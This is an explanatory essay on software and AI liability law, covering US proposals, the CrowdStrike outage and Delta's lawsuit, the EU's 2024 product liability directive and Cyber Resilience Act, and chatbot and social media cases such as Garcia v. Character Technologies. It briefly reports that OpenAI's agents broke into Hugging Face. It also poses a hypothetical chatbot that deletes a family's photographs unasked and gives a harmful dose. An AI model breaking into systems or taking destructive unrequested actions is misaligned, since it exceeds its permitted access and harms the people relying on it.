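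The cap would have given less protection than the commission seems to have intended, because it appears to apply to each lawsuit separately. Musser gives the example of SolarWinds. In 2020, hackers used the company's network software to break into its customers' systems. Its customers included 425 of the Fortune 500. If each of the 425 won the maximum in its own lawsuit, SolarWinds would owe almost 64 times its annual revenue. The draft would also have given victims nothing for an attack during the 90 days, however careless the developer had been in creating the flaw. Congress did not enact it.

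The Biden administration revived the idea in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, arguing that markets often reward companies for selling insecure products and leave the public to pay. It called for a law that would stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability in their contracts. It also proposed a safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability if they met a stated standard for secure software development. Volunteers who write open-source software, which anyone may use and adapt for free, would not be liable. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, reviewed 123 articles on software liability and found none that supported holding open-source developers liable.

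The safe harbour was much more contentious. In 2024 Jim Dempsey, a lawyer who writes about security policy, proposed a three-part system. Developers would be automatically liable for certain inexcusable practices, such as building in a password that the customer cannot change. A safe harbour would protect developers that followed a recognised process for writing secure code, and courts would apply product liability rules to the remaining cases. Steven Lipner, a software security specialist, doubted that fixed lists of flaws would help much, because a flaw that is dangerous in one program can be harmless in another. A safe harbour gives developers certainty but has the same weakness, because a company that protects military secrets should do far more than a general checklist requires.

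No liability law followed. The administration had more success using the government's power as a customer. A 2021 executive order led to a requirement that federal suppliers confirm they followed secure development practices, and a supplier that lied could face penalties under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. President Biden added requirements in January 2025. President Trump revoked many of them that June, and the White House objected to "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the general confirmation requirement and let each agency decide what to ask of suppliers. Musser thinks it would probably take another major cyberattack on the government to show whether the Trump administration could be persuaded to support liability.

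### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage

Almost all of these proposals cover only vulnerabilities. Two of the most expensive software failures in history suggest that leaving out ordinary bugs is a mistake.

In 2017, hackers backed by the Russian state broke into the systems of Linkos Group, a Ukrainian company that made a popular accounting program. They hid a back door in the program's updates and used it in June to release NotPetya, malicious code that spread through company networks and made computers unusable. It reached businesses around the world and caused losses of about $10 billion.

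On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to Falcon, a program that runs deep inside the Windows operating system to detect attacks. According to the company's later analysis, the update required 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing input from memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to repair them one by one. Musser puts these losses at about $10 billion too.

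Musser argues that CrowdStrike was much more to blame than Linkos. A sophisticated foreign attacker had targeted Linkos, while CrowdStrike appears to have rushed out an update without proper testing. It also sent the update to everyone at once. The security researchers Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier wrote that the outage would not have been a major failure if CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of its users first, then 10%. If losses were proportional to the number of users, stopping at 1% would have reduced them from $10 billion to $100 million. Yet a law limited to vulnerabilities could make Linkos pay and would not apply to CrowdStrike, because nobody had hacked it.

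Linkos is a less convincing example of an innocent firm than Musser suggests. After the attack, the head of Ukraine's cyber police said that antivirus companies had repeatedly warned the firm about its poor security. The Solarium draft would also have made Linkos liable only if it had known about a vulnerability for 90 days without fixing it. But Musser's criticism holds for CrowdStrike, which would not have been liable under any proposal limited to vulnerabilities.

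It is also hard to say which bugs are vulnerabilities. Some become exploitable only on computers set up in a particular way, or when somebody invents a new method of attack. Musser gives the example of a driverless car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign because someone has stuck tape on it. The person who stuck the tape there has not broken through any security barrier, so it isn't clear whether the car has a vulnerability or an ordinary bug.

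A vulnerability can also be expensive without an attack. In 2021, after researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs, one federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. Liability proposals that require an attack would not cover that cost. Repairs can also do harm. Intel's patch for a flaw in some of its processors could slow them by up to half. Customers sued for negligence, but a court dismissed those claims in 2024 under the economic loss rule.

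Musser's most practical objection is that liability for vulnerabilities alone would encourage developers to rush their patches. Suppose a developer is close to a 90-day deadline and can release a patch today or spend two more weeks testing it. Waiting would cause an expected $1 million in hacking losses. Releasing it today has a 5% chance of causing an outage that would cost customers $100 million, an expected loss of $5 million. Waiting is better for the customers, but the developer would be liable only for the hacking, so it would save money by releasing the patch today. Musser adds that governments may want the quick patch anyway, because it shuts out foreign spies, even if it leaves ordinary users worse off.

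### Malpractice, for customers only

Musser proposes instead that developers be liable for all kinds of careless flaws, but only to customers and a few others in "near-privity", a relationship almost as close as a contract.

Courts already let clients of professionals such as lawyers and accountants sue for financial losses despite the economic loss rule. A lawyer can't promise to win a case, only to work carefully, and a client usually knows too little to judge whether the lawyer has done so. The law therefore adds a duty of care that doesn't depend on the contract, and courts are suspicious of clauses that exclude it. Musser thinks software customers are in the same position, because no developer can promise a program without bugs and customers can't inspect the code. He would not let developers disclaim all liability for the harm their bugs cause.

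A court would then ask whether the developer had been as careful as a competent member of the profession. Vulnerabilities could still matter more than other bugs if professionals normally fixed them sooner. Outsiders could sue only in narrow circumstances, for instance if a developer wrote a program for one client knowing that a small, identifiable group would rely on it. Open-source volunteers would not need a special exemption, because they have no contract with their users.

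American courts have rejected computer malpractice claims since *Chatlos* in 1979, largely because programmers have no licence or agreed training. Malpractice also usually applies to individuals, whereas most programmers work for large companies. Musser admits both problems but says malpractice is still a better starting place than product liability.

His limit would also leave many victims without a claim. If hackers break into a shop's software and steal its customers' data, the shop could sue the developer but its customers could not. Musser replies that the shop's costs are usually far larger than any one customer's, so its lawsuit would still give the developer a reason to be careful. That may be true, but deterring the developer does not compensate the customers. He accepts that the limit would not remove the risk of ruin either, because a developer with thousands of business customers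 can harm all of them at once.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines is testing how much a direct customer can recover under existing law. It cancelled about 7,000 flights after the outage and says it had $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, although it saved $50 million on fuel, as Gizmodo reported. In October 2024 Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court. Its claims included breach of contract, fraud, product defect, gross negligence and trespass on its computers.

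Delta chose its claims to get around the usual obstacles facing a customer. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Delta to recover a few million dollars at most, even if it wins, because of a limit on damages. But Georgia courts generally don't allow a contract to excuse gross negligence, the failure to take even slight care. Delta also tries to take the dispute outside the contract by claiming trespass. It says CrowdStrike installed the update without its knowledge or consent, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike replies that the subscription agreement allowed it to update Delta's computers, ch-aviation reported.

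On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike continue. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could try to prove gross negligence. The judge relied on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update "on one computer". She also allowed the trespass claim. Reports differ on the other claims: ch-aviation wrote that all but two withdrawn claims would proceed, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported that the judge had rejected the claims for fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices. The ruling only allowed Delta to try to prove its case. Georgia judges dismiss lawsuits at this stage only when the plaintiff could not possibly win.

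In March 2026 the two companies were still exchanging evidence, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in CrowdStrike's annual report. CrowdStrike said it could not yet estimate what the various claims might cost. It had already recorded about $178 million in expenses from the incident, after insurance, over two financial years.

If the case reaches a jury, Delta's own conduct will matter. The Associated Press (2024) reported that other airlines recovered faster and that the US Department of Transportation was investigating why. The department has since closed that investigation. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say that Delta had outdated systems and turned down offers of help. The argument of Beard and colleagues still applies here, because Delta could have done little to prevent the crash but may have been able to shorten the disruption. A jury could find that CrowdStrike caused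 the outage and still leave Delta to bear its losses from the later days.

The passengers have done worse than Delta. They had no contract with CrowdStrike and sued it for negligence and public nuisance. In June 2025 a federal court in Texas dismissed their case because a federal law on airline deregulation overrides state-law claims about airline services. In a passage quoted by CrowdStrike, the court said it made no difference that the defendant was a software company and not an airline. The passengers' appeal was still pending in March 2026. The court did not address whether a software developer owes a duty to strangers, so the ruling would not help CrowdStrike against other plaintiffs such as hospital patients.

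Insurers have covered some of the loss. United Airlines says all but one of its cyber insurers paid its claim for the outage, and it is suing the other, Homesite, for $5 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Homesite replies that third parties have already compensated United in full, Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports. United's experience supports the Supreme Court's view in *East River* that businesses can insure against products that fail. But insurance works best when only a few customers have losses at a time, and a single faulty update can lead thousands of companies to file claims on the same day.

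### When finding flaws becomes cheap

Negligence law requires a developer to make a reasonable effort to find flaws, not to find every one. Musser observes that most vulnerabilities cost almost nothing to fix once found, so the main question is how much to spend on searching for them. By 2026 AI tools could search code much more cheaply than human experts, which lowers the cost of precaution in Learned Hand's formula.

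A reasonable developer could decide against an expert review that costs $500,000 and would prevent $200,000 of expected losses. But if an AI tool can find the same flaws for $20,000, and fixing them costs little, a developer that does not use it is probably negligent. Attackers can buy similar tools, which makes them more likely to find and exploit any flaw the developer leaves in place. A victim could also run the tool on an old version of the program to show that it would have found the flaw. That evidence would be fair only if the tool was available when the developer should have used it.

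Under ordinary negligence, a developer could be liable for not using the tools even if its competitors weren't using them either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand rejected that defence because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. Malpractice law gives more weight to what professionals normally do, so Musser's proposal might let developers wait longer before using AI tools than ordinary negligence would. He notes, however, that juries can override professional custom in exceptional cases.

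When tools make flaws easy to find, rules based on what a developer knows also become harder to apply. Under the Solarium draft, a tool that reported 1,000 vulnerabilities in one day would start 1,000 deadlines of 90 days. The developer would have to work out which reports were correct and which flaws were dangerous, then test each patch well enough to avoid an outage like CrowdStrike's. The draft could also reward a developer for not looking for flaws, as could the American Law Institute's warranty against known defects. A negligence rule avoids this because it also covers flaws that a developer should have found. It could also allow more time for minor flaws if the developer was dealing with the dangerous ones first.

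Better tools can show that a developer was careless, but they don't change the economic loss rule or the terms of a licence. If Delta is right, CrowdStrike could have prevented the 2024 outage without AI by testing the update on a single computer. Even if Delta proves this, the limit on damages could reduce its claim from hundreds of millions of dollars to a few million.

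## Europe makes software a product, 1985 to 2026

In the European Union, a developer can't use a licence to limit what it owes someone injured by a defective product. European lawmakers banned such limits in 1985 but left it unclear whether software was a product. In 2024 they passed a law that defines software as a product, while American courts were still deciding the question case by case.

### The 1985 directive

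*Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) came after the thalidomide disaster, in which a drug taken during pregnancy caused severe birth defects and families struggled to win compensation. It required each member state of the European Communities to pass its own law making producers liable for damage caused by defective products, without proof of carelessness. A product was defective if it lacked "the safety which a person is entitled to expect". The victim still had to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

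The 1985 directive defined "product" as "all movables", plus electricity. A disk is movable, but a downloaded program has no physical form. Kiefer notes in *Software providers beware* that the directive lacked clear rules on software.

The liability was also less strict than its name suggests. A producer owed nothing if it proved that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it put the product into circulation. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. If the defence depended on what a reasonable producer would have discovered, it would amount to a negligence test. According to a case summary by BIICL, a British legal research institute, the European Commission sued Britain because it thought the British statute applied a test based on a reasonable producer's conduct instead of the objective state of knowledge. The EU's Court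 of Justice dismissed the case in 1997 because no British court had yet applied the statute that way. But it confirmed that producers are judged against the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of industry practice.

On that reading, the defence gives a developer little protection over an ordinary software bug, because better testing would have exposed it. Two other limits on liability mattered more. Property damage counted only above 500 ECU (a forerunner of the euro) and only for items in private use. And a producer was not liable for a defect that probably arose after it put the product into circulation, so a developer whose update broke a sound program could readily argue that it was not liable.

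### Software, AI and information

The replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product. Its recitals, as given in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), make clear that this includes AI systems, whether a customer runs the software on a device or reaches it through the cloud. Recitals explain a directive's purpose and guide courts but don't bind them. The developer of an AI system is its manufacturer, and so is a company that sells someone else's system under its own name, which makes many deployers liable too.

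Information is still not a product under European law. The recitals exclude the content of media files and e-books, and "the mere source code of software". This is much the same line as in *Winter*, where an American court treated a mushroom guide differently from a pilot's chart. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that a mistake in a health column did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot that gives the same advice is harder to classify, because it is software and its output is information.

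Free and open-source software is exempt from the directive if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does asking for personal data in return, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds a volunteer's free component into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in that component and the volunteer is not. This rule would have applied to Log4j, a free component, but the directive does not cover the staff time that agencies spent dealing with its flaw.

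### Which losses count

Under the directive, people, but not companies, can claim compensation for three kinds of damage. The first is death or personal injury, which now includes medically recognised harm to mental health. The second is damage to property other than the product itself, which no longer has to exceed 500 ECU. The third, the destruction or corruption of data, is new. Victims can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as lost income after an injury or the cost of restoring files. Whether they can recover anything for pain and suffering depends on national law.

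For the last two kinds of damage, coverage depends on whether the owner uses the property or data for work. A laptop used both at home and for work is covered, but files on it are not if the owner uses them for work at all. The European Parliament and Council excluded work files to avoid the risk of too many lawsuits. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves, though victims may have claims under other laws. The directive counts destroying data as damage but not leaking it, so a hacker who only copies a family's files causes no damage under the directive.

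The directive would therefore not have helped most of the plaintiffs in the software cases so far. Triangle, Mortenson and Delta were companies. The subpostmasters were people, but Horizon cost them money in the course of their work. Lawmakers changed the law for individuals who are hurt or lose personal files, but left the rules on economic loss unchanged. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a customer. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

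### Updates, learning and hackers

A product remains in the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. During that time, the manufacturer can no longer escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if its own software, a bad update or the lack of an update needed for safety caused the defect. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

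An AI developer would find it difficult to plead that nobody could have predicted what its system would do. The development risk defence is still available, but it now covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so knowledge gained after the launch counts against the manufacturer. The defence also depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone could have foreseen a particular answer. Everyone in the industry knows that chatbots sometimes invent facts, so a developer would need to show that the best available tests could not have found the flaw behind the error.

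A hacker's crime does not reduce what the manufacturer owes if the vulnerability made the product less safe than the public could expect. In Europe, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability for such a defect by arguing that the attack broke the chain of causation, an argument available to American defendants. Customers who carelessly ignore a security update may receive less compensation, or none.

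The same rule applies when a third party shares the blame. It would have let the victims in *Benavides* collect the full $129 million in compensation from Tesla instead of only its 33% share, leaving Tesla to pursue the driver for the rest. They could not have claimed punitive damages under the directive, which provides only for compensation.

No contract can exclude or limit these rights, and member states can no longer cap a producer's total liability. The 1985 directive had let them cap it at 70 million ECU for deaths and injuries from identical items. A manufacturer that builds a small software company's program into a product can agree not to ask that company to contribute to compensation, but the victim can still sue both.

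### Getting and using the evidence

Victims must still prove a defect, damage and causation, but the new directive helps them get evidence. A victim who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Courts must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document. They can also require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form. Court-ordered disclosure is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, where people suing Toyota had already obtained its source code. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the member states, reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the disclosure duty goes beyond the country's existing rules on documents.

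The court then has several presumptions to work with:

| What the victim shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
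| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut all of these presumptions. The one for obvious malfunctions resembles the American inference that Bookout's lawyers relied on. The last one is meant for cases like hers and cases involving AI. European courts often require a high degree of probability, but under this presumption a victim needs to show only that a defect was likely. Someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how it works, or even why the way it works makes the case hard to prove.

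In England, which is outside the EU, courts still presume that a computer was working, a presumption that counted against the subpostmasters. Under EU rules, a company's failure to hand over required records is a reason to presume a defect.

Businesses dislike the presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has called for official guidance on them. The request is reasonable because the directive does not define "excessive difficulties" and national laws may not use the same test. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals used less demanding language, which might let victims rely on the presumption more easily.

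### When and where the rules apply

The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market, or are first used commercially there, after 8 December 2026. The date in the original text was 9 December, but a correction published in May changed it. The 1985 directive still applies to older products, no matter when the injury happens.

That boundary is hard to draw for software. An update, or an AI system's own learning, can legally create a new product if it substantially modifies the old one. Where product safety rules set no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also increase the danger or change its nature. If a company launched a chatbot in 2025 and replaced its model in 2027, a victim would argue that the new model made the chatbot a new product, while the company would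 call the change a routine upgrade it had always planned.

Many states will miss the deadline. By August 2026, only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had passed their laws, according to both Reed Smith and *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026). Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

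Germany followed in October. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirmed that the law had passed. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reported that German consumers can use the new rules from 9 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Austria was further behind. Its parliament had not received a government bill five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

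The delay matters because a directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another. Until Austria passes its new law, a victim there will have to rely on the old one, though courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws will also differ. Finland does not allow the development risk defence at all, while Germany keeps it for software. A developer could therefore owe compensation in Finland, but not in Germany, for the same undiscoverable defect.

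### The Cyber Resilience Act

The directive makes a company pay if a missing security update causes covered damage, but it does not oblige anyone to supply updates. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 creates that duty. Because it is a regulation, it applies in every member state without a national law. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess the security risks, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Under the Act as adopted, most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027.

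The duty to report began earlier, on 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or learns of a severe security incident, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. These deadlines are much shorter than the 90 days in the Solarium Commission's draft, but they apply only to reports, not patches.

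Regulators enforce the Act with fines, and none of that money goes to victims, but the Act can still help them in court. If a product breaks one of the Act's security rules and the rule was meant to prevent the damage that followed, a court must presume that the product was defective. A court takes the safety rules into account, but a product that meets all of them can still be defective, so Europe has no equivalent of the safe harbour that the Biden administration proposed.

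### The directive that failed

In September 2022, alongside the new product rules, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive for people who sue under national negligence law. It would have helped with claims by companies and with losses that product liability leaves out, such as those from discrimination.

The proposal's main tool was a presumption of causation. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a required check of the data for a recruitment program, and the program rejects a qualified applicant. She may be able to prove that the developer was careless and that the program rejected her, but not that skipping the check changed the decision. Under the proposal, she would have had to show that the developer broke a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, that the breach had probably influenced the output and that the output caused her loss. The court would then have presumed that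 the breach led to the rejection, and the developer could have tried to rebut that presumption. For high-risk systems, courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence.

Technology trade associations said the AI Act and the new product rules made the proposal unnecessary. Consumer groups thought it too weak, because victims would still have to prove carelessness. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement and planned to withdraw the proposal. Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat leading the Parliament's work on the text, objected. The Commission withdrew it later that year as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

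The argument over AI liability returned in October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, and the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative", said Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green. The new product rules already treat an AI system that injures someone the same way as the charger, which weakens her comparison. But she also wanted the law to cover testing and development, where there is a gap, because a manufacturer is exempt from the product rules if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of liability for harm before commercial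 release.

### The photographs and the dose

Suppose a family pays €20 a month for a chatbot that can also organise files on their computer. An update makes it delete 6,000 photographs the family had not backed up, and a specialist charges €1,500 to recover them. The same update makes the chatbot worse at arithmetic. The mother asks it how much of a medicine she can take, follows the answer and spends a week in hospital. Her medical bills and lost earnings come to €40,000. The licence limits damages to one month's fee.

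Under the 1985 directive, the family would first have to persuade a court that the chatbot was a product. They would then have to prove what was wrong with it, using whatever records national procedure let them obtain, and answer the objection that the fault arose after the sale. For the photographs, they would also need the court to treat files as property. Even if it did, the threshold would reduce a claim for €1,500 to about €1,000. The cap in the licence would not protect the developer from a claim under the directive, but it could still limit a claim for breach of contract.

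If the developer first sells the chatbot in January 2027, in a country that has passed its law, the claim for the photographs becomes fairly simple. Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026) uses almost the same example to explain the new rules to Dutch readers. The family must show that the chatbot, not a failing disk or one of the children, deleted the files. The program's logs should show this, and if the developer withholds them after a court order, the court will presume a defect. Deleting photographs without being asked is also an obvious malfunction. The family should recover the full €1,500.

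They could receive much less if the photographs were gone for good, because there would be no recovery bill to claim and national law would determine whether they were compensated for the sentimental loss. The directive would not cover any pictures the mother had used to advertise her business.

Her own injury is clearly a covered loss, but it is less clear that her claim would succeed. The developer would argue that a wrong dose is information, like the newspaper's advice about horseradish. She would reply that the newspaper printed a fixed text, whereas a program produced this error as it ran. Her argument seems better because the recitals expressly include AI systems and refer to damage that software causes "through its execution", but no court has decided the point under the new directive.

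She would also have to show that the chatbot was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A notice telling users to consult a doctor would not be enough to protect the developer from liability, because a warning can't make a defective product safe and people foreseeably ask chatbots about medicines. Unlike deleted files, a fluent wrong answer is not an obvious malfunction, so she would probably need the developer's test results from before and after the update. If those showed a sharp rise in errors about doses, a court could find a defect directly, or presume one if the remaining technical questions were too hard for her to answer. She would still need evidence that she took the dose the chatbot recommended and that the medicine made her ill.

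The correct dose was printed on the packet, so a court might find her 25% to blame and award her €30,000. If a pharmacist had carelessly confirmed the chatbot's figure, the developer would still owe her €30,000, but could try to recover part of it from the pharmacist.

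## Apps and chatbots in American courts, 2021 to 2026

Unlike Europe, the United States has no general rule that software is a product, so plaintiffs have had to argue the point case by case. They made their first real progress in lawsuits over social media apps, and some of the same lawyers then sued over chatbots.

### Snapchat's speed filter

On the evening of 28 May 2017, three young men were driving in Walworth County, Wisconsin. Their car reached 123 mph, ran off the road at about 113 mph and hit a tree, killing all three. Shortly before the crash, one of the passengers had opened the photo-sharing app Snapchat and used its Speed Filter, which added the user's current speed to a picture. Snapchat also awarded trophies without telling users how to earn them, and many users suspected that a picture taken at 100 mph would win one.

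The parents of the two passengers sued Snapchat's owner, Snap, for negligent design. They said news articles, an online petition and at least three earlier accidents should have made Snap aware of what its users believed. Snap had warned people not to use the filter while driving, but the parents said the warnings did not work.

Snap relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an internet company as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. For example, if a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the user but not the network. The trial judge dismissed the case under section 230.

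The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in an opinion by Judge Wardlaw. She reasoned that the parents blamed the filter and the trophies, which Snap had built itself, rather than anything a user had posted. Snap could have made those features safer without changing any user's pictures, so its duty came from designing a product rather than from publishing. She added that the parents could not have blamed Snap for showing the young men pictures of friends speeding.

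The ruling did not decide whether Snap had been careless or whether the filter had caused the crash. It also left open whether an app is a product under strict liability, because the parents had sued for negligence. In *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter* (2021), law professor Eric Goldman found the opinion hard to interpret. He wrote that section 230 probably still applied when a design defect caused harm through other people's posts, and he expected the parents to lose ultimately. Snap removed the filter that June.

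The Supreme Court of Georgia considered the same filter in 2022. The plaintiff had not been using Snapchat, but a driver who was allegedly using the filter at more than 100 mph had hit his car. The court held that a designer's duty can extend to people like him if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable.

### One feature at a time

Thousands of plaintiffs, including families and school districts, sued Meta, Snap and the owners of YouTube and TikTok, claiming the companies had designed their apps to addict children. The companies replied that a social network is a service, not a product.

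In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, considered each feature separately rather than each app as a whole. She asked whether the feature resembled part of a physical product or was closer to ideas and expression. Parental controls were easy to compare to the child locks on medicine bottles. She also found that section 230 barred design claims about several of the features that plaintiffs considered most addictive.

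| Alleged design defect | Could the design claim continue? |
|---|---|
| Weak parental controls and age checks | Yes |
| Accounts that are hard to delete | Yes |
| Filters that change a user's appearance | Yes |
| A feed that never ends | No, because of section 230 |
| Recommending children's accounts to adults | No, because of section 230 |

The plaintiffs could still argue that the companies should have warned users about the risks of addiction.

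A month earlier, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees similar cases in the California state courts, had instead ruled that the apps were not products. She dismissed the strict liability claims but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. In November 2025 she cleared the first of these cases for trial, as Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025) reported.

A Los Angeles jury decided the first of these cases in March 2026. It found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The jury held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. *The lawyer who beat Meta in a landmark addiction trial* (Herrera, 2026) profiles her lawyer, Mark Lanier. The verdict shows that a jury will blame harm on an app's design. The jury did not decide whether an app is a product, because Judge Kuhl had already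 removed that question from the case.

Six million dollars is trivial for Meta, but if 2,000 plaintiffs each won that much, the total would be $12 billion. The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, the figure that *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) gives for social media verdicts. That money was a penalty under the state's consumer protection law, not compensation for victims. In August, Meta settled with state attorneys general over its treatment of teenagers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) suggests that the settlement encouraged the attorneys general to pursue other technology companies.

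### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots playing celebrities and fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* recounts that his therapist didn't know about the app and suspected social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a few last messages with the chatbot and died by suicide moments afterwards.

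His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. On 21 May 2025, Conway let most of the case continue, without deciding whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

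The company argued that strict liability could not apply because its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The company also called the app a service. Conway drew a distinction much like the one in *Winter*, the mushroom-guide case. She ruled that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expression within it, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

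That line is hard to draw for a chatbot, because the alleged harm came through the words it produced. Conway reasoned that Sewell could have had the harmful conversations only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning fits a missing age check well, since a 14-year-old who can't open the app never sees the conversation, but it is weaker if the plaintiff complains only that the chatbot said something terrible, because the defect is then nearly the same as the expression.

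Conway also let Garcia sue Google as the alleged supplier of a component, the underlying AI technology. If other courts agree, a developer could be liable for an injury caused by an app that another company built on its model.

The court did not decide whether Section 230 applied, because the company had not relied on it. *Lemmon* suggests why it may be a weak defence for chatbot developers. The section protects companies from liability for information that other people provide, but a developer arguably helps create its chatbot's answers.

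The company relied on the First Amendment instead. American courts have long rejected most claims that a song, film or game led somebody to suicide. In 1988, for example, a California court threw out a case against Ozzy Osbourne over the suicide of a teenager who had been listening to his records. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. She also allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, so it could raise the issue again after both sides had gathered evidence. Her ruling was therefore more cautious than the rejection of this defence described in Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025).

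*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, told MLex that a chatbot's words lack the "expressive intent" behind a book or a song. But users may want to read those words whether or not anybody intended them, and the developer makes choices about what its chatbot should say. The better argument for Garcia is that the First Amendment would not necessarily protect the company from a claim about age checks, even if every answer counted as speech.

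No appeals court resolved these questions. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, without disclosing the terms. As with the Therac-25, the settlements left later plaintiffs with no judgment to rely on. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like Conway's might give plaintiffs false hope.

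### Raine and the other cases against OpenAI

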